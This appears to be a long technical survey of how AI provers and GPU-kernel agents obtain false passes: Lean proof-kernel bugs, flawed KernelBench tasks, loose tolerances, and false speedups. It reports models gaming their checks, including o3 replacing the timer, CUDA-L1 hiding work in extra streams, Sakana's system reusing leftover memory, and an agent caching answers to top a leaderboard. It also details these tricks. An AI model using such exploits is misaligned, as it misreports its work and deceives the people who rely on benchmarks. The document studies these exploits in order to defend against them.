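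Comparator rejected the proof because it writes the proof out as text and reads it back in before checking it. In the text, the malformed number becomes the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, which makes the proof invalid.

GasStationManager, who works on SafeVerify, fixed the tool within six hours but thought the kernel was also at fault, because any arithmetic it does itself should be robust. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, replied that numbers were a distraction. He argued that the kernel relies on Lean's normal operations having built every object it receives, and that it cannot check every memory address it follows. An attacker who can place arbitrary data in its memory will therefore find some way to make it go wrong.

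Under the replacement test, the checker and the harness share the fault, so both sides are partly right. A perfect kernel would have rejected the malformed number, and a perfect harness would never have passed it on, so either would have prevented the false pass. The fault is also shared for Hulin's bug, which a better kernel fixes and comparator already avoided.

The Collatz bug is only in the checker. The bad definition survives being written out as text and read back in, so a harness that delivers it correctly to the kernel still gets a false pass. The overflowing reference counter is also a checker fault. The mistake is outside the kernel's own code, but the kernel cannot check a proof correctly if the runtime frees its memory too early. The overflow that Gopinathan's agent found in April was in the same runtime but did not produce a false proof.

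The official kernel also relied on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions could make the kernel accept wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using GMP 6.1.2.

Native evaluation produced another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September, describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. If a program requested one byte at an astronomically distant position, the compiled function returned the whole string, although its logical definition gives an empty one. Native evaluation therefore "proved" that the result was not empty, contradicting Lean's ordinary evaluation, which proves that it is empty.

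The company's staff found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review skill. They were therefore looking for faults, though they do not describe setting out to prove a false theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch five days later.

Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, and `#print axioms` shows that the proof relies on compiled code. As with other failures of native evaluation, the fault lies partly in the checker and partly in the harness.

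In all these cases the mistake was in a program, not in the logic it implements. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that even a flawless kernel would depend on Lean's logic being consistent, meaning that the logic cannot prove a contradiction. For a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem, consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved theorem is true. If the theorem were false, four specific numbers would violate it, and Lean could confirm this by calculation. Lean could then prove both the theorem and its negation, which is a contradiction. For theorems that could be false without any calculation showing it, the guarantee requires the stronger assumption that everything Lean's logic proves is true.

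### Has reward alone led a model to a soundness bug?

There is no public case of a prover finding a soundness bug in a proof kernel solely through training that rewarded accepted proofs. The nearest example is the `apply?` trick that DeepSeek's model learned, but it relied on a fault in Lean's front end, not its kernel.

Stérin was deliberately looking for proofs of False, but the release notes on Hulin's bug and de Moura's postmortem on Kumar's don't include the instructions the model received. If Kumar only asked a model to settle the Collatz conjecture, and it attacked the kernel without being told to, that would be an important case. This is unlikely, because Breitner wrote in November, months after reviewing the fix for the Collatz bug, that he had seen no unprompted attempts.

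Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, argues in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager on future cases, that models trained on Lean proofs will learn to cheat. Max's reasons are that companies have strong financial incentives to do this training and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Max thinks this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of the bugs it reported deliberately or whether some turned up when a model was gaming its reward.

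The published descriptions suggest a deliberate search. De Moura writes that Selsam used an AI specialized in cybersecurity for the first group of bugs, and Lean's release notes attribute the last three to adversarial testing with AI. But these brief accounts come from the people who received the reports, and they don't explain how OpenAI first noticed each bug. The company could have used the same tools to investigate a suspicious training result. Max's suspicion could therefore be right, but there is no positive evidence for it.

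De Moura, who hears from AI companies, has said that their systems sometimes try to cheat. But there are many ways to cheat in Lean, and some, such as adding an axiom or redefining divisibility, don't require a fault in the kernel.

Models have these easier tricks available, and they are also unlikely to find a kernel exploit by chance. The known kernel exploits need things that ordinary proofs don't contain, such as a malformed definition and code that sends it directly to the kernel, whereas both ingredients of the `apply?` trick can occur in ordinary Lean code.

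Suppose an exploit needs three unusual steps, each of which appears independently in one attempt out of 100. All three would occur together about once in a million attempts, or about once every 122 rounds at the 8,192 attempts per round that DeepSeek used. An attempt with only two of the steps would earn no reward, so training would not gradually lead the model towards the exploit.

A successful exploit might also go unnoticed. Kumar's proof claimed to settle a famous conjecture, yet three days passed before someone reduced it to a proof of False. Large projects are hard to inspect even when people want to. Xena describes an attempt, at Anthropic's request, to look at the company's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A personal computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

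The estimate of one success in a million attempts also assumes trial and error, but a model that understands the kernel's code can combine the steps deliberately. In January, Böving suspected that the only reason nobody had yet attacked Lean through corrupted compiled files was that too few people in its community had the skills and motivation. By August, an OpenAI model had helped find a memory fault in the runtime that could lead to a proof of False.

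A model may be able to exploit a kernel bug without discovering it. Lean's developers publish details of each fault they fix, and they have added working exploits to public collections of tests so that the same mistakes don't return. Future models may learn about these exploits from their training data, as Kumar's model may have learned about the fault in nanoda. Researchers also often keep using old versions of Lean. Vamshi and Yang's experiments in 2026, for example, used version 4.15, which has none of that summer's fixes. If a developer trained a model with such a version and allowed metaprogramming, the model could earn rewards with a kernel exploit it had learned from a bug report.

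## How do wrong GPU kernels pass correctness tests?

A wrong GPU kernel can pass its tests much more easily than a false proof can get past Lean's proof kernel. The tests use only a few inputs and accept approximate answers, and some tasks can be solved without the computation their designers intended.

### What a KernelBench task asks for

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. A hundred are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Another hundred chain several operations together, so a model can save time by fusing them into one GPU kernel that doesn't store the intermediate results. The remaining fifty are complete neural networks.

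Each task is a short Python file in which the class `Model` contains the reference program and the function `get_inputs` generates the inputs. The AI has to write a class, `ModelNew`, that can replace `Model`.

Ouyang and colleagues ask the AI for custom CUDA code in their prompt, but they let it leave some of the operations in PyTorch. The test compares only outputs, so a `ModelNew` that calls the same PyTorch functions as the reference will always pass. Its speedup is about 1, so it should not count towards fast_1, but it does count towards fast_0, the correctness rate.

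### Copying the reference program

Such copies became a bigger problem when people used KernelBench for training. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model of that name with reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks. They scored each incorrect program 0 and each correct one 0.3 plus its speedup. A copy of the reference therefore scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while an original GPU kernel that works but takes twice as long as PyTorch scores only 0.8. The first version of their training used this score as the reward. In the final version, the model revised its program over several turns, and each attempt's reward also included a discounted share of later attempts' scores, so an incorrect program could receive some reward if it led to a correct one.

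In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often earned rewards for work done by PyTorch. Sometimes it copied the reference code, or wrote a CUDA kernel that didn't work and added a fallback to PyTorch in case of errors. It also wrote CUDA code that it didn't use, and submitted an empty subclass of `Model`, which inherits all of the original's behavior in Python.

Baronio and colleagues explain why a weak model is especially prone to this. The first version of their training samples 16 answers to a task, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's weight, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. Suppose 15 answers fail and receive 0, while one copy receives 1.3. The average is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the copy gets a weight of about 3.9. If eight of the 16 answers had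 succeeded with equal rewards, each would have had a weight of 1. Training therefore reinforces a single copy much more strongly when the model rarely succeeds honestly.

The researchers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but it took a milder shortcut. In tasks with several operations, it wrote CUDA code for simple steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. Under this stricter rule, training still raised the share of 100 new tasks the model solved from 56% to 82%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, describe the same tendency toward trivial operations, along with hardcoded outputs, as a general weakness of rewards based only on correctness and speed.

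### Tasks with a constant answer

Some tasks had an answer that didn't depend on the input. For example, some early KernelBench tasks took the mean of a softmax. Softmax produces n proportions that sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. With 1,000 numbers, a program can write 0.001 without reading its input and always be correct. Even a perfect checker would have to accept it, so the fault is in the specification.

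*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more elaborate example. The task performs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, and then applies softmax. The averaging leaves one number at each position, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The AI-written GPU kernel therefore uses 1 as the result, and a comment in the code explains why. It ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference. Its source code still contains the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses what they compute, so the compiler could remove them.

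Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI had found such cases while testing their system for writing GPU kernels. On the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels, the system reached an average speedup of 3.13x. They then excluded tasks whose outputs were all close to zero, hardly varied, or hardly depended on the input, along with tasks where Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the reference program as wasteful. The average speedup on the remaining tasks was 1.49x.

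About 60 of the 88 tasks the researchers excluded are on their list only because the reference is wasteful, so this drop does not measure cheating. One such task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference treats the diagonal matrix like any other. If it has 1,000 rows, the reference does 1,000 multiplications for each output number, although one is enough. An AI-written GPU kernel that did only the necessary multiplication ran 51 times as fast. The kernel is correct and useful, but its speedup mostly reflects the wasteful reference. A few extreme results also have a large effect on an average. If the figure of 3.13 covers all 200 tasks, the two examples described here contribute almost 0.9 of it.

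The Scaling Intelligence Lab says METR had already removed 43 tasks for similar reasons. In KernelBench v0.1, the lab repaired most of the faulty tasks, for example by moving a softmax that came after a global average. It kept some redundant operations because real neural networks contain them too.

### Repairs that abandon the optimization

A model can also get a broken GPU program to pass its tests by giving up the speed the program was written for. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) call this "repair by degeneration" in *CUDA Beaver*. It was a common failure when they gave seven models 213 broken GPU programs to repair, with the error messages and up to five attempts at each.

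Suppose a matrix multiplication kernel gains speed by copying blocks of numbers into a small, fast memory on the chip, but the copying code contains a wrong index. A useful repair corrects the index. A model can also get the correct output by deleting the copying code and having the kernel read every number from the slower main memory, but this removes the optimization.

The models scored much lower when repairs also had to be fast. GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs with no speed requirement, but 15.5% when a repair had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as a reference program. MiniMax-M2.7 had the smallest drop, from 13.5% to 5.0%.

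Li and colleagues point out that these drops alone don't prove degeneration, because a strong reference program would also cause them. They looked at repairs that succeeded only after the first attempt. About a third of these ran slower than the reference, with the share ranging from 9.1% to 56.2% depending on the model. This is better evidence, but a repair may also be slow because the program's design was never going to be fast. The original doesn't run correctly, so its speed can't serve as a comparison.

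### How a tolerance hides missing work

A sound task can still have a checker that accepts incomplete work. Take the KernelBench matrix multiplication in which each output number is a sum of 131,072 products. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The product of two such numbers is 1/4 on average, so each sum is about 32,768. With both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.01, the permitted gap is

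0.01 + 0.01 × 32,768 ≈ 328

A program that leaves out the last 1,000 products makes each sum about 250 too small and still passes. If both tolerances are 0.0001, the permitted gap is about 3.3, and the test catches that program. It would still miss a program that leaves out three products, because no product can be greater than 1 and the three add up to at most 3.

KernelBench actually draws this task's inputs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. On these inputs, the program that skips 1,000 products would fail even at the looser setting. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so a typical sum has a magnitude of about 360 and the permitted gap is about 3.6. Skipping 1,000 products changes the sum by about 32. Whether a tolerance is strict or loose therefore depends on the inputs.

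Inputs centred on zero hide other mistakes. Suppose a task multiplies 256 numbers from this normal distribution. The product is typically around 10⁻⁷¹, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so the reference returns 0. A program that writes 0 without multiplying anything would pass every test. Unlike the constant answer for the mean of a softmax, 0 is not correct for every input, since the product of 256 ones is 1. A perfect checker would reject that program, so the fault is in the checker.

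Lange and colleagues flagged a KernelBench task that takes products this way, and the Scaling Intelligence Lab replaced it in v0.1. The lab also added an option to draw inputs from several distributions, some strictly positive, but the normal distribution is still the default.

KernelBench also fixes the shape of the inputs. Lange and colleagues built an alternative, robust-kbench, that tests each GPU kernel on several input shapes and several sets of starting values. It can also test the backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training. Lange and colleagues then ran kernels on shapes other than the one their system had optimized them for. Two simple kernels, for layer normalization and a small linear layer, lost performance, but a more complex one, for part of an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

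They also asked language models to check each program for errors before running it. After tuning on 30 examples per type of error, the models were right about compilation errors 82% of the time, memory errors 80% of the time, and numerical errors 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Numerical errors were the hardest to recognize from the code, and they are also the errors that a loose tolerance lets through.

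### A 104-fold speedup from garbage

*Case Study* (January 2026), from the company Wafer, describes a GPU kernel whose meaningless output passed a correctness test because the tolerance was loose. Wafer's agent was working on a KernelBench task that combines a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training) and softmax. The agent fused all three into one kernel for an AMD MI300X processor, and the harness reported a speedup of 104.89.

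The agent's program used too much shared memory, a small, fast memory on the chip. The processor allows each group of threads 65,536 bytes. The program stored 16,384 numbers of 4 bytes each, which fills this space exactly, and also declared two arrays of 128 bytes each, which put it 256 bytes over the limit. AMD's software at the time, ROCm 6, launched the program anyway, and the program used memory outside its allocation when it read and wrote the two arrays.

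The garbage output passed because the correct numbers were small. The softmax divides a total of 1 among 16,384 outputs, so the average output is about 0.00006. The test had an absolute tolerance of 0.001, more than 16 times that average, so a program could have returned 0 in place of a typical output and passed. Even the tolerance of 0.0001 that *The FM Agent* uses would have allowed this, although it would have caught errors in the larger outputs.

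Wafer's staff noticed the problem because the speed was implausible. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion multiplications, and the program had supposedly finished everything in 0.02 milliseconds. They retested the program by hand with their existing checks, and it passed again. It crashed immediately on the newer ROCm 7, because that version does not launch a program that requests too much shared memory.

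Wafer then added a test that runs each program several times on the same input and requires identical output. Garbage from stray memory changes between runs, so the faulty program fails. A program that always returned 0 would still pass. The test would also reject some correct programs, because a GPU kernel that adds numbers in a varying order can produce slightly different last digits.

The published code looks like a sincere attempt with an error in its memory budget, and nothing in it suggests that the agent meant to exploit the tolerance, although Wafer calls the case reward hacking. The result is dangerous either way, because an automatic search for the fastest program would have kept it. Both the checker and the harness contributed to the failure, since a perfect checker would have rejected the output and ROCm 7 would have stopped the program before it produced any.

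### Faster alone, but no faster in use

A program can compute the right answer, run faster than the reference and still have no practical benefit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by the company Weco AI for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often this happens. Its full text is an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the same team's larger follow-up.

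The researchers gave 43 KernelBench tasks, including normalization and attention operations, to agents that used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5. At each of 100 steps, an agent edited its program, saw how fast it ran in isolation, and used a tree search to choose which version to continue from. The researchers then inserted the finished GPU kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained. The agents never saw this second measurement. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the GPU kernel was faster in isolation but training failed or was no faster.

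By this definition, 73.8% of the results were reward hacking. Without any countermeasure, the rates were 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. The share of tasks with an improvement in isolation exceeded the share with a real improvement in training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

The definition also includes honest work. Suppose normalization takes 2% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training time falls by only 1%, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel the gain. A GPU kernel that doesn't compute gradients will fail in training, but KernelBench tests only the forward pass and doesn't require gradients. The 73.8% figure therefore shows how poorly KernelBench speedups predict faster training, not that the agents cheated on three quarters of the tasks.

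In a second experiment, the agents worked on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of difficult scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. The agents could see their scores on a few instances of each problem, and the researchers scored the final programs on the full hidden set. 46.8% of the results improved on the visible instances but not on the full set. This comparison is cleaner because both scores measure the same kind of performance.

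The researchers also tried having the agents review their own history for signs of exploitation. On KernelBench, reviewing after a random 15% of steps reduced the exploitation rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps did not reduce it. Part of the effect may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work. Reviewing after every apparent improvement lowered the rate on KernelBench to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

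Selection for high scores does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies the same comparison to agents that a search process had repeatedly rewritten and selected by their scores on other tasks. Their rate of reward hacking on KernelBench fell from one selected agent to the next, although the search process never measured it. The researchers could not determine which rewrites caused the drop.

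### When the tests are the specification

In Lean, the statement and the proof kernel are separate, so a person can examine one without the other. GPU benchmarks often mix the specification with the test. In KernelBench, the `get_inputs` function both defines which inputs a program has to handle and supplies the test inputs. If it only generates numbers whose product rounds to 0, a program that always returns 0 arguably does everything the task requires, but it is wrong if the reference program is the specification.

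Where the fault lies can therefore depend on a single sentence in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues allow the AI to leave operations in PyTorch, so a copied convolution exposes a fault in their specification. The prompt that Baronio and colleagues published forbids most of PyTorch's neural-network functions, so the same copy violates the task, and a test that accepts it has a checker fault. Similarly, a slow, degenerate repair satisfies a task that requires only correct output. If the task also requires the model to preserve the optimization, the test has to measure speed as well.

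In much of software development, the tests are the only written specification. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had aimed to pass more than 900 test programs from GCC, a widely used compiler, and it passed them all. It passed 83.3% of the 299 tests that Zhao and colleagues chose. In almost all the failures, it did not reject an invalid program, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two.

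The GCC collection contained only valid programs, so it gave the developers no reason to make the compiler reject anything. The tests were an incomplete checker if the specification is the C standard, but if the collection itself is the specification, the compiler fully met it and the specification is at fault.

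## How do GPU kernel agents obtain false speedups?

A GPU kernel can give the right answer in every test and still get a false speedup, because a separate part of the harness measures its time. Agents have obtained false speedups through four things that affect the measured time: which stream the work runs in, what earlier programs left in memory, whether the inputs are new, and whether the submitted code can access the timer.

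### Work outside the timed stream

KernelBench's time marks, one before and one after a program's work, miss anything that runs in a different CUDA stream. Suppose the reference needs 5 milliseconds, and the replacement needs just as long but moves its work to a second stream:

| Time (ms) | Timed stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | First mark | Idle |
| 0.02 | Hands the work over | Starts computing |
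| 0.05 | Second mark | Still computing |
| 5.02 | Idle | Finishes |

The harness measures 0.05 ms and reports a speedup of 100 because it waits for the whole processor to finish only after the second mark. The answer is still complete by the time anything reads it. If the harness waited before the second mark, it would measure about 5 ms and report a speedup of 1.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to speed up KernelBench's tasks. In the first version, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) used this shortcut, hiding work in extra streams, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If that figure is a plain average and the other 168 programs were as fast as those of the finished system, the 82 must have had an average apparent speedup of nearly 50-fold.

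The training method could make a false speedup especially influential. Each program's score served as its reward, and the program also went into a database. Later prompts drew two examples from that database, with a preference for fast ones, so the model could be given its own programs with false speedups as examples to improve on.

Li and colleagues thought prompt instructions were not enough, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream. To limit the influence of any single score, they also subtracted the average reward from each reward, divided by the standard deviation, and capped the result at 1.5. In the earlier example from *Kevin*, where one copied program among 16 attempts got a weight of 3.9, this cap would reduce the weight to 1.5. They justify the number by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already substantial, but the cap applies to standard deviations, not speedups. The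 finished system has a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

A second stream can also produce a real speedup. Suppose a task has two independent computations of 2.5 ms each, and the processor has room to run both at once. A program that puts them in separate streams can finish in about 2.5 ms instead of 5, and a timer that waits for both streams will correctly measure a speedup of 2. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) still ban extra streams in *SOL-ExecBench*, Nvidia's benchmark of 235 tasks. They accept the loss because the large computations in language models typically gain little from extra streams.

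Their agents also found a subtler way to hide work, using CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph records a series of GPU operations once so that a program can replay them with little overhead. In one submission, the main computation ran in a stream that the recording did not cover. The recording pass computed the right answer and left it in the output memory, but the replays did nothing. If the computation takes 5 ms and an empty replay takes 0.01 ms, a harness that times only the replays reports a 500-fold speedup. Lin and colleagues call this an exploit, although a programmer could cause the same fault by forgetting to pass the right stream to one function.

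A program can also delay its work until the timer has stopped. GitHub users found a program in CUDA-L1 that returned an object that looked like a matrix but contained only the two inputs. The multiplication started when the correctness test tried to read the result. On a 5 ms task, the timer might stop at 0.01 ms and the multiplication run from 1 to 6 ms. Li and colleagues now require the program to return an ordinary block of numbers, with memory allocated for it, before the timer stops.

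The model also reduced sizes that the task had fixed, such as the number of examples in a batch, which left less to compute. The timer measures the smaller job accurately, but the checker should reject it because it is smaller than the task specifies.

### Answers left in memory

A program that does no arithmetic can return an answer left in memory, as in an earlier example, because PyTorch usually keeps released blocks for reuse without erasing them. The same trick produces very large speedups:

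| Time (ms) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | The reference starts. |
| 5.00 | The reference finishes. The harness copies the answer elsewhere and releases the block. |
| 5.10 | The replacement requests a block of the same size and gets the old one. |
| 5.11 | The replacement returns the block unchanged. |

The returned numbers match the copy exactly. The replacement took 0.01 ms, so its measured speedup is 500x. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system for generating GPU kernels that prevents this by keeping the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so that PyTorch cannot reuse that memory for the replacement.

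The best-known memory exploit involves the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. According to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana claimed that the system's GPU kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave much lower figures for a typical task. It counted 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks as successes, meaning the new program was at least as fast as PyTorch. The median speedup was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250, but a few operations reached 50x or more. Sakana also published more than 17,000 GPU kernels that it described as verified.

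Because the programs were public, a reader who posts as main_horse was able to run them and found that the system had cheated. Sakana acknowledged this two days after the date on the report, in a post that Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) preserves. The system had sometimes escaped the correctness check by exploiting the way the test program handled memory.

The answer the programs reused was most likely the reference's own. The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists empty programs that pass this way among the common exploits for KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which also tested Sakana's published GPU kernels, warns that agents can extract the reference's results.

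Sakana's search could spread a false pass even though Sakana did not train a model on its scores. The system repeatedly asked several language models for new programs and showed them up to five earlier ones that had passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. An empty program that passed the test with a near-zero time would appear last, as the best example so far. The system also archived successful programs and used them as examples for related tasks.

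Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, withdrew the largest claims. He put the likely improvement at 10% to 100%, or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to a Nikkei Asia article cited in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The web address of the original announcement now leads to the later paper on stricter testing, in which Lange and colleagues write that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes.

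Both medians in the first report fall within Ha's range. A few enormous false speedups barely affect a median, but they can produce a headline about hundredfold gains. The medians could still be wrong, because some of the 186 successes may also have been false passes.

### Stored answers

Harnesses usually run a program many times and average the results, because a single measurement is unreliable. If they repeat the same input, the program can compute the answer once, store it, and return it in every later run. When the first run takes place before the timer starts, the program never pays for the computation:

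| Time (ms) | Timer | Submitted program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 30.0 | Off | Receives an input, computes the answer and stores it |
| 30.0 to 31.0 | Off | Waits while the harness checks the answer |
| 31.0 to 32.2 | On | Receives the same input and returns the stored answer |

The computation takes 30 ms, but the measured time is 1.2 ms, a false speedup of 25.

These numbers are close to those in a real case from July 2026. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* (Twinkle, 2026) describes an entry in a competition run by GPU MODE, a GPU programming community. Twinkle is an AI agent working for a competitor who enters as msuiche. The task was to find the eigenvectors of many symmetric matrices (the directions that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips) and their eigenvalues (the factors by which it does so). The entry took first place with an average of 1.203 ms over 13 workloads, while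 the second-place entry took 7.1 ms. Twinkle's fastest program without stored answers took 29.9 ms.

The harness checked every answer, including those from the timed runs, and all were correct. It also cleared the processor's hardware cache before each timed run, but the program had stored its answers in a Python dictionary, which this did not clear. The program spent most of the remaining 1.2 ms recognizing the input.

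The program recognized an input by comparing its shape and 256 of its numbers with those of inputs it had seen before. The largest inputs contained about 168 million numbers, so two different inputs could agree in all 256 places. The program would then return the correct answer for the earlier input instead of the new one. No test in the competition exposed this flaw.

Twinkle says the instruction was to improve a leaderboard score, so the agent was not directed to look for bugs. Days of work on better mathematics had brought small gains before the agent tried storing answers. Twinkle thanks a person for contributing to the experiment, so it's unclear how much of the idea came from the agent. The entry was no longer in the ranking when the account appeared.

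Whether storing answers counts as cheating depends on the specification. A service that often receives the same matrix should store the result, and for that service 1.2 ms would be a real response time. But the competition was meant to compare how fast programs solve a new problem. A perfect harness would have measured that by giving the program a new input for every timed run.

CUDA-L1's model also stored answers, but it recognized inputs by their memory address. Li and colleagues write that such a program should fail when a new input appears at an old address, but that the old answer was sometimes within the tolerance of the new one. Nvidia's agents used the same trick, and Lin and colleagues now move the input to a slightly different address before each run and use a language model to look for stored answers in the submitted code. Moving the input would not have stopped Twinkle's program,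 which recognized inputs by their values.

### Code that reaches the timer

Many harnesses load the submitted program into the same Python process that measures its time. Any code in a Python process can replace functions while the process is running, including the function that reports elapsed time. Suppose a submitted program replaces that function and takes 5 ms to run. When the harness calls the replaced function, it returns 0.001 ms. If the reference program also takes 5 ms, the harness reports a speedup of 5,000 even though the submitted program is no faster.

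In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model, when given the task of making a GPU operation faster, successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs (21%). For example, it replaced calls to the timer so that they recorded a minimal time. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which summarizes METR's findings, also reports that METR detected attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts across its tasks.

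With 24 runs, the true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 42%. The rate was still far above the average for other tasks, perhaps because the score depended on a single number that the model's code could change. METR was testing the model, not training it, and scored each successful reward hack as 0. OpenAI had trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but these runs don't show whether it learned this trick during that training.

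Replacing the timer resembles what Meituan's prover did when it changed the text around a Lean theorem. In both cases, the model changed how the harness interpreted the code under test but left the code itself alone.

### False speedups in live competitions

Public competitions expose a harness to many participants, who can look for weaknesses if they can read its code. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) studied three competitions to write GPU kernels for AMD processors in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. People and coding agents took part, and the evaluation code was public. Participants' exploits ranged from manipulating the timer to obtaining physically impossible scores.

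KernelGuard detects cheating by applying fixed rules written by experts and flagging run times that are too short for the hardware. It also uses a language model to search for exploits. The model's findings rated high-confidence become new fixed rules, which take less compute to apply and are easier to audit.

The competitions received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before the organizers added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were hacks, a drop of almost 90% in the rate.

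The drop is encouraging, but to measure the detector's accuracy we would need to know how many honest submissions it rejected and how many exploits it missed. Some participants may have given up after their first exploit failed, or switched to tricks that nobody recognized. According to its PyPI package page, *KernelGuard*, anyone can install the rule-based detector, so an agent could test a submission against it before entering.

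These totals combine people and agents, so they can't show which group cheated more. They also count submissions rather than participants, so a single agent that submitted the same exploit 1,000 times would account for about a fifth of the 4,889.

In Nvidia's tests, agents wrote all the submissions, and the harness flagged 14.5% of them for reward hacking. The agents worked in rounds, and in each new round they could build on programs that had passed in the previous one. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, so reviewers could not read what the program did. The higher rate does not prove that agents cheat more than people, because the tasks and the flagging criteria were different.

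Similar weaknesses exist on other hardware. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, guards against stored answers, altered timers and work hidden outside the measured period. Developers do not always report such precautions. A comparison of GPU kernel systems in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), current to November 9, lists no stated measures against cheating for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve or for AVO, a system in which an agent revises programs for seven days. Either may have had undisclosed protections.

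### Times that are physically impossible

A simple calculation can expose some false speedups without any knowledge of the trick. A processor can do only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes, so every computation has a minimum time. The Scaling Intelligence Lab works this out for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100:

- The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At 990 trillion operations per second, these take at least 0.138 ms.
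- The program must read two matrices and write one, about 96 MB in total. At 3.35 TB per second, this takes at least 0.029 ms.

The two can overlap, so the minimum is the larger number, 0.138 ms. If a harness reports 0.01 ms for this task, something is wrong. But if a program takes 0.8 ms and the harness reports 0.2 ms, the calculation does not reveal the error, because 0.2 ms is still above the minimum.

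A time below the calculated minimum can also be legitimate. Suppose the first matrix is diagonal, as in the KernelBench task described earlier. The program then only needs to read the second matrix, multiply each row by one number, and write the result. This moves about 67 MB and could take as little as 0.02 ms. A check using a minimum based on full matrix multiplication would wrongly flag it as a false speedup. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation uses only the shapes of the inputs and misses shortcuts that depend on the values, so they treat a time below the minimum as a reason to inspect both the program and the calculation.

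### Honest measurement error

Timings can also be wrong without any exploit. The processor needs a little time to launch each GPU kernel, and on small tasks the launch time can hide real differences in speed. Suppose launching takes 0.010 ms, the reference computes for 0.004 ms, and the replacement for 0.002 ms. The computation is twice as fast, but the measured times are 0.014 and 0.012 ms, a speedup of only 1.17. Dozens of KernelBench tasks were originally this small. The Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged them in version 0.1, and the time for one task, which sets negative numbers to zero, rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

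Wafer found a less obvious error in its own harness. Arellano, in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, explains that the harness timed the reference, compiled the AI-written program, and then timed that program. Compilation took about 30 seconds, during which the operating system moved the harness to a different CPU core. The new core's cache did not yet contain the data needed to launch GPU kernels, so the first launches were slow.

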